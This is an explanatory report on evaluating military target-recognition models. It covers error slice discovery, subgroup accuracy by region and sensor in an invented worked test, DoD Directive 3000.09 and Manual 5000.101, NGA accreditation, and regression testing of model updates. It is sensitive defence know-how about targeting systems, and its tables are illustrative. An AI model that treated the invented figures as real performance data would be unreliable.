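Automated search, often called error slice discovery, looks through the test results for weaknesses missing from the planned list. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did this by using a program to group X-rays. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines an error slice as a group of images that are similar enough for a person to see what they share, and on which the model's average penalty exceeds its overall average by a set margin. The search uses labelled images kept out of training because a model makes few errors on its training images.

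Domino, a well-known method, uses a network trained on pictures and captions to turn each image into a list of numbers. As *CASPER* (2026) describes it, a statistical model then groups images using both these numbers and the tested model's errors. Domino compares each group with a store of phrases and uses the closest, perhaps "vehicles under trees", as its description. Because the numbers come from a separate network, they may preserve differences that the tested model has learned to ignore.

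For detectors, *VISLIX* (2025) crops a wide area around each false or missed detection so that the surroundings influence how errors are grouped. Its examples from a car detector include a group of errors at an airport and another involving motorcycles. The program discards isolated errors as noise, which makes sense for common failures, but if a test set has three misread ambulances, the program might discard all three.

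The evidence on reliability is mixed. *HiBug2* (2025) cites three studies that found that methods like Domino often struggle to produce coherent groups. It proposes listing visual attributes first and then searching their combinations for high error rates. *CB-SLICE* (2026) reports that the number of groups strongly affects their quality, although users often choose it by rule of thumb. It also reports that its own method recovers known failures and finds new ones, but this is its developers' assessment. *GH-ESD* (Zhang et al., 2025) states that existing benchmarks mostly test whole-image classification with simple planted shortcuts, such as birds shown against the wrong background. Success on those benchmarks is weak evidence that a search would find a detector's failures in drone or radar images.

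Searching for weak subgroups also makes the lowest-score problem worse. Among 1,000 arbitrary groups of 30 images with a true accuracy of 90%, about two would score 70% or less by chance, and a program that uses the errors to form its groups will find groups that score even lower. Testers should treat its results as suggestions for which images to collect next. If it proposes "trucks beside water", they should photograph other trucks beside water and score the model on those images.

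### A worked report

Suppose a team tests an invented model on 1,000 images from three regions and three sensors. Each image shows a different vehicle, and the team has kept only widely separated images from each flight, so it treats them as independent. Before the test, it writes down these rules:

- The model may alert analysts in a given region with a given sensor if the lower end of the interval for accuracy there is at least 75%. The intervals allow for the number of combinations tested.
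- It may propose targets there only if, in addition, the upper end of the 95% interval for the share of ambulances it labels as military vehicles is at most 5%.
- It may not be used in an untested combination.

The model gets 900 images right.

| Subgroup | Right / images | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 900 / 1,000 | 90% | 88–92% |
| Desert | 562 / 600 | 94% | 91–95% |
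| Forest | 202 / 230 | 88% | 83–91% |
| Steppe | 136 / 170 | 80% | 73–85% |
| Daylight camera | 570 / 620 | 92% | 90–94% |
| Thermal camera | 211 / 230 | 92% | 87–95% |
| Radar | 119 / 150 | 79% | 72–85% |
| Car | 560 / 600 | 93% | 91–95% |
| Military truck | 221 / 250 | 88% | 84–92% |
| Tank | 107 / 130 | 82% | 75–88% |
| Ambulance | 12 / 20 | 60% | 39–78% |

The next table gives the combinations of region and sensor. The team tested seven of the nine, so it uses 99.3% intervals.

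| | Daylight camera | Thermal camera | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desert | 287 / 300 (91–98%) | 187 / 200 (87–97%) | 88 / 100 (77–94%) |
| Forest | 178 / 200 (82–94%) | 24 / 30 (56–93%) | **Not tested** |
| Steppe | 105 / 120 (77–94%) | **Not tested** | 31 / 50 (43–78%) |

The model is allowed to alert analysts when it uses any of the three sensors over desert, or the daylight camera over forest or steppe. The 80% figure for steppe is an average of 88% for the daylight camera and 62% for radar, so it doesn't describe either sensor. The thermal camera's 92% comes mostly from desert, and nobody has tried that camera over steppe.

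The model scored 80% on thermal images of forest, which is above 75%, but 30 images are too few to pass. If it kept scoring 80%, it would need about 550 images to meet the rule. If its true accuracy there is 90%, about 60 might be enough.

The model is not allowed to propose targets anywhere, because it labelled 5 of the 20 ambulances as military vehicles, or 25%, with an interval of 11% to 47%. Even 0 errors out of 20 would have failed, because the interval would still have reached 16%, above the limit. To pass, the team would have needed at least 73 ambulances with no such errors, or 73 in each combination if the limit must hold for each one separately. The team could have calculated this before the first flight and either found more ambulances or tested the model only for alerts.

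## Official test and accreditation rules

The US military's official rules require tests in realistic conditions and assume that models will change after they enter service. However, the two main documents, a directive on autonomous weapons and a manual on testing systems that contain AI, don't explicitly require a separate score for each region, sensor or class. Both predate the Pentagon's 2026 drive to field AI faster.

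### The directive on autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's *Directive 3000.09* (2023) covers autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets on their own, and semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. Testing must give "sufficient confidence" that these weapons work as expected in realistic environments against an enemy who adapts. The directive sets no minimum accuracy and leaves thresholds for risk and reliability to the department's research and engineering office.

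Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The main exceptions are certain human-supervised defensive weapons that attack only equipment. A modified weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, environment, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those of the approved version and so fall outside the earlier approval.

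The directive doesn't define "substantially", so whether a change requires a new review depends heavily on how officials word the first approval. Moving a drone from desert to snow would probably require one if they approved it for attacking tanks in the desert, but might not if they approved it for attacking tanks in open country. Its accuracy could fall just as far in either case.

Most of the recognition software in use today probably never goes through this review. The directive excludes unarmed platforms and systems that aren't weapons, which seems to leave out software like Maven that shows people possible targets. Semi-autonomous weapons need testing but no senior review, because an operator chooses the target. That exemption relies on operators checking what the software suggests, but the officer who approved Maven's conclusions with a rapid series of "Accept" apparently didn't check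 them.

In urgent cases, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. The separate testing requirements still apply, but without the review, senior officials don't verify that the tests were adequate.

These rules may soon change. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* ordered the Pentagon to revise the directive. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the Pentagon had 90 days to update it and must then review it every year. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* puts the deadline in early September, but as of late October the Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a new version.

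CSIS argues for treating a kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. That could bring software like Maven under the directive. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* favours a more limited update to the existing definitions.

### The manual on operational testing

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers AI systems that the department acquires, whether or not they are weapons. It focuses on models trained on labelled examples, as most target recognition models are. For now it excludes generative AI, so it wouldn't cover general-purpose models like those in the Vals AI experiments.

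The manual distinguishes four sets of data:

| Dataset | Purpose | Shared with developers? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Train the model | Yes |
| Validation | Adjust the training settings | Yes |
| Test | Assess the finished model | Yes |
| Independent test | Assess performance in operational conditions | No |

The independent test set must represent operational conditions and include examples unlike the training data. It must also have no "common instance" with the other three sets. Two neighbouring video frames are different instances, so testers could follow this rule literally and still test a model on near-copies of its training images, unless they also held out whole flights.

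The manual's rules on coverage come closest to requiring subgroup results. Test plans must explain how the test data relate to the training data, including how well they cover the expected conditions. One possible measure in the manual is to check which combinations of features in the operational environment also occur in the dataset, which is similar to the combinatorial coverage that Lanus and colleagues use. Testers must also collect evidence of performance "across the full space" in which the system will operate, and a single average would hardly meet that requirement.

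Programmes must also prepare model cards, short documents that the manual defines as giving benchmark results "in a variety of conditions". A card with separate rows for desert and snow would show a failure in snow. But the manual doesn't list which conditions to include, so a programme could meet the definition with rows for day and night and leave out snow. It also doesn't specify how many images each condition needs or what should follow from a low score.

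For the final test reports, the manual refers to other documents, including the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), so the manual alone doesn't determine whether the people who approve a system see the results for each condition.

### The National Academies study

The 2023 National Academies study of Air Force testing found that procedures developed over 70 years of flight testing don't transfer directly to AI, and it called for AI-specific policies and procedures "as soon as possible". The Pentagon has since put much of this in writing. Besides the 2024 manual, it published two non-binding guidebooks in 2025. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (Department of Defense, 2025) covers tests during development. The other, issued that September, covers autonomous systems and includes a section on Directive 3000.09 (Department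 of Defense, 2025).

The study divides AI into three categories that need increasingly broad tests. Testers can evaluate an "element", such as a detector inside a larger system, by itself. An "independent system" such as Maven combines several elements, so testers also have to check how they work together. Tests of a "joint cognitive system", such as a pilot and an aircraft that share a task, must include the person. A table of a detector's accuracy by region and sensor is therefore only part of the evidence needed for a system like Maven.

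The committee wrote that the right amount of testing depends on urgency, risk and how predictable the system has to be, and it didn't set a fixed amount. It also wrote that the precautionary principle should guide the Air Force without unduly constraining it.

The Air Force had little practice applying formal test rules to AI at the time. The committee learned that the service hadn't yet bought any modern AI through its standard process for major programmes, except possibly for classified ones. Its AI projects were research, demonstrations, prototypes or upgrades to existing systems.

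### Accrediting imagery models

In 2024, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) announced a pilot called Accreditation of GEOINT AI Models (AGAIM). GEOINT, or geospatial intelligence, is the analysis of imagery and location data. According to DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation*, the pilot aimed to create a government standard for assessing how robust and reliable computer vision models are. The agency's director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said it would provide a standard evaluation framework, recognise good models and identify where others need to improve. It would cover generative AI as well as computer vision.

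Whitworth stressed that correct identification could spare the United States from having to apologise for a mistake. But DefenseScoop's account gives no pass mark and doesn't mention separate results by region or sensor. Without separate results, accreditation would have the same weakness as an overall accuracy score. A model accredited mainly on desert images could still count as approved when used in a forest. An accreditation that named the model version, sensors, regions and classes tested would avoid this, and users could see when they were about to use the model outside those conditions.

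The NGA also manages development of Maven's computer vision models, so it could be accrediting models from its own programme. Its experience with imagery makes it well qualified to design the tests, but the results would be more credible if an outside tester ran them with its own withheld images.

### The push for faster fielding

The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy treats speed as decisive and, as Pierson describes it, calls for single accountable leaders, aggressive timelines and measurable outcomes. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports an order for a policy requiring vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Depending on the contract, such a term might stop a vendor from limiting a model's use to the regions and sensors it was tested on.

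In March 2026 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg signed a memo making Maven a program of record, which gives it permanent status and its own funding. Air Force Times, citing Reuters, reported that the memo pushed for adoption across all the services by September. Permanent status could bring more formal testing. But adoption within about six months would quickly take the models to new places and sensors, leaving testers little time to collect images from those conditions.

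The Pentagon has cut the staff who would oversee this testing. In a May 2025 memorandum, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reduced the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous size. The office wrote the 2024 manual and, under Directive 3000.09, approves operational test plans for major weapons programmes and directs some of the testing after later changes. More frequent updates would give the smaller office more to review.

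Hegseth also cut the workforce of the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence by about 90% in early 2026, and US Central Command's civilian casualty assessment team from ten people to one, according to a Politico report cited by Air Force Times. Investigating civilian deaths is one of the few ways to discover after a strike that a target was misidentified, so the cuts make it harder to measure errors in the field, even though these staff don't test recognition models.

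The pressure increased that autumn. Hegseth complained that war was changing faster than "the process to support it", according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. On 30 September he launched Project Agincourt, which is meant to lead to a new command for autonomous warfare. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that the project will try out an acquisition process based on rapid testing and fielding. A Senate bill would create a similar command with its own authority over operational testing, so the organisation responsible for expanding the use of these systems might also judge whether they work.

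In a letter quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, the project's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, promise that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" will decide which systems the military expands. They also want commanders in the Pacific and Europe to choose different mixes of systems, which could discourage the assumption that success in one theatre guarantees success in another.

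Combat can reveal problems that a test range misses, but it is a poor way to measure recall, because nobody has a complete list of the tanks that were present. Combat results also arrive after the system has made its mistakes, as in Maven's first use in Somalia.

### Frozen models and new evidence

Pierson objects that slow approval keeps models from being updated. She wants the original authorisation to cover retraining, updates and monitoring, so that they don't depend on later reviews. The war in Ukraine supports her case. The battle for Kyiv lasted just over five weeks, so an update that had to wait for the end of a 90-day cycle like the one Probasco describes could have arrived too late. Keeping the old model was also unsafe because it had performed badly in Ukraine.

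The argument for retesting is that a good score for an earlier version is only indirect evidence about the current one. Retraining a model for one condition can lower its accuracy in another, and according to the manual, training twice on the same data can produce different models.

Neither the directive nor the manual requires a freeze. Before the department fields an autonomous weapon that needs senior review, it must show that the weapon can be reprogrammed quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. The manual requires testing to keep pace with the model's development. Pierson's proposal is compatible with both documents if the authorisation also specifies the tests that each update must pass. The remaining disagreement is about which tests must come before an update goes into use and which can follow.

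The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) recommends making tests more efficient by adapting safety policies to AI-enabled and autonomous systems. A failed test of an uncrewed aircraft, for example, doesn't put a pilot at risk. CNAS also warns that technical scores may not match performance in operations. A quick automated test can therefore reject bad updates, but passing it doesn't prove that an update will help analysts.

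### Retesting after an update

The manual requires test plans to state how often a model is trained and what regression testing follows. Regression testing means running the old and new versions on the same withheld images to see whether anything got worse. Here is an invented example for an update trained on extra snow images:

| Test images | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Desert (500) | 470 right (94%) | 445 right (89%) |
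| Snow (100) | 40 right (40%) | 75 right (75%) |
| All (600) | 510 right (85%) | 520 right (87%) |

Suppose an updated model scores higher overall but lower on desert images. Because both versions classified the same images, testers can look at the answers that changed. If the update fixed 20 desert errors and introduced 45 new ones, 65 answers changed between right and wrong. If the two versions were equally accurate in the desert, each change would be as likely to be a fix as a new error. With independent images, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 0.3% of the time, so the loss in the desert is probably real.

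The programme could use the new version in snow and keep the old one in the desert rather than reject the update. This would also reduce the need to retest every version everywhere. The new version would still need tests in snow on ambulances and other protected classes, since the 75% doesn't show how it classifies them.

Running the comparison takes little time. Safdar and colleagues report that their detector takes 4.5 milliseconds per image. At that speed, one version could process 10,000 images in 45 seconds. Collecting and labelling images from the new region takes much longer, so an overnight retest is realistic only if a team has been setting aside labelled test images from the start.

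Test images also become less useful each time a programme reuses them. Suppose a harmful update has a 2.5% chance of passing by luck. If developers submit 20 such updates and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.975^{20}$, or about 40%. Developers who see which images their model got wrong can also adjust the next version to those images. Testers therefore need to keep the images secret and add new ones regularly. The manual suggests expanding the independent test set over time.

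Some effects of an update appear only when people use it. If an update raises all the confidence scores, a fixed threshold will let through more reports, and analysts may start to skim them. The threshold may have to change even if the new version ranks objects as well as the old one did.

Repeating a full trial with soldiers after every overnight update would be impractical. A workable compromise would be to run the automated comparison after each one, add a short check with analysts when the number or type of reports changes noticeably, and repeat the full trial for a new region, sensor or target class. These triggers would be clearer than the directive's "substantially differ" because a programme could write them down before the first update.

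Testing would also have to continue after release. The manual requires testers to support detecting changes in the incoming data promptly and returning to an earlier version. This monitoring would catch missed targets only if people labeled a sample of images that included some in which the model reported nothing. Returning to an earlier version helps only if that version still works. In Ukraine in 2022, it would have brought back a model that had already failed, so it would have been safer for analysts to search the images themselves.
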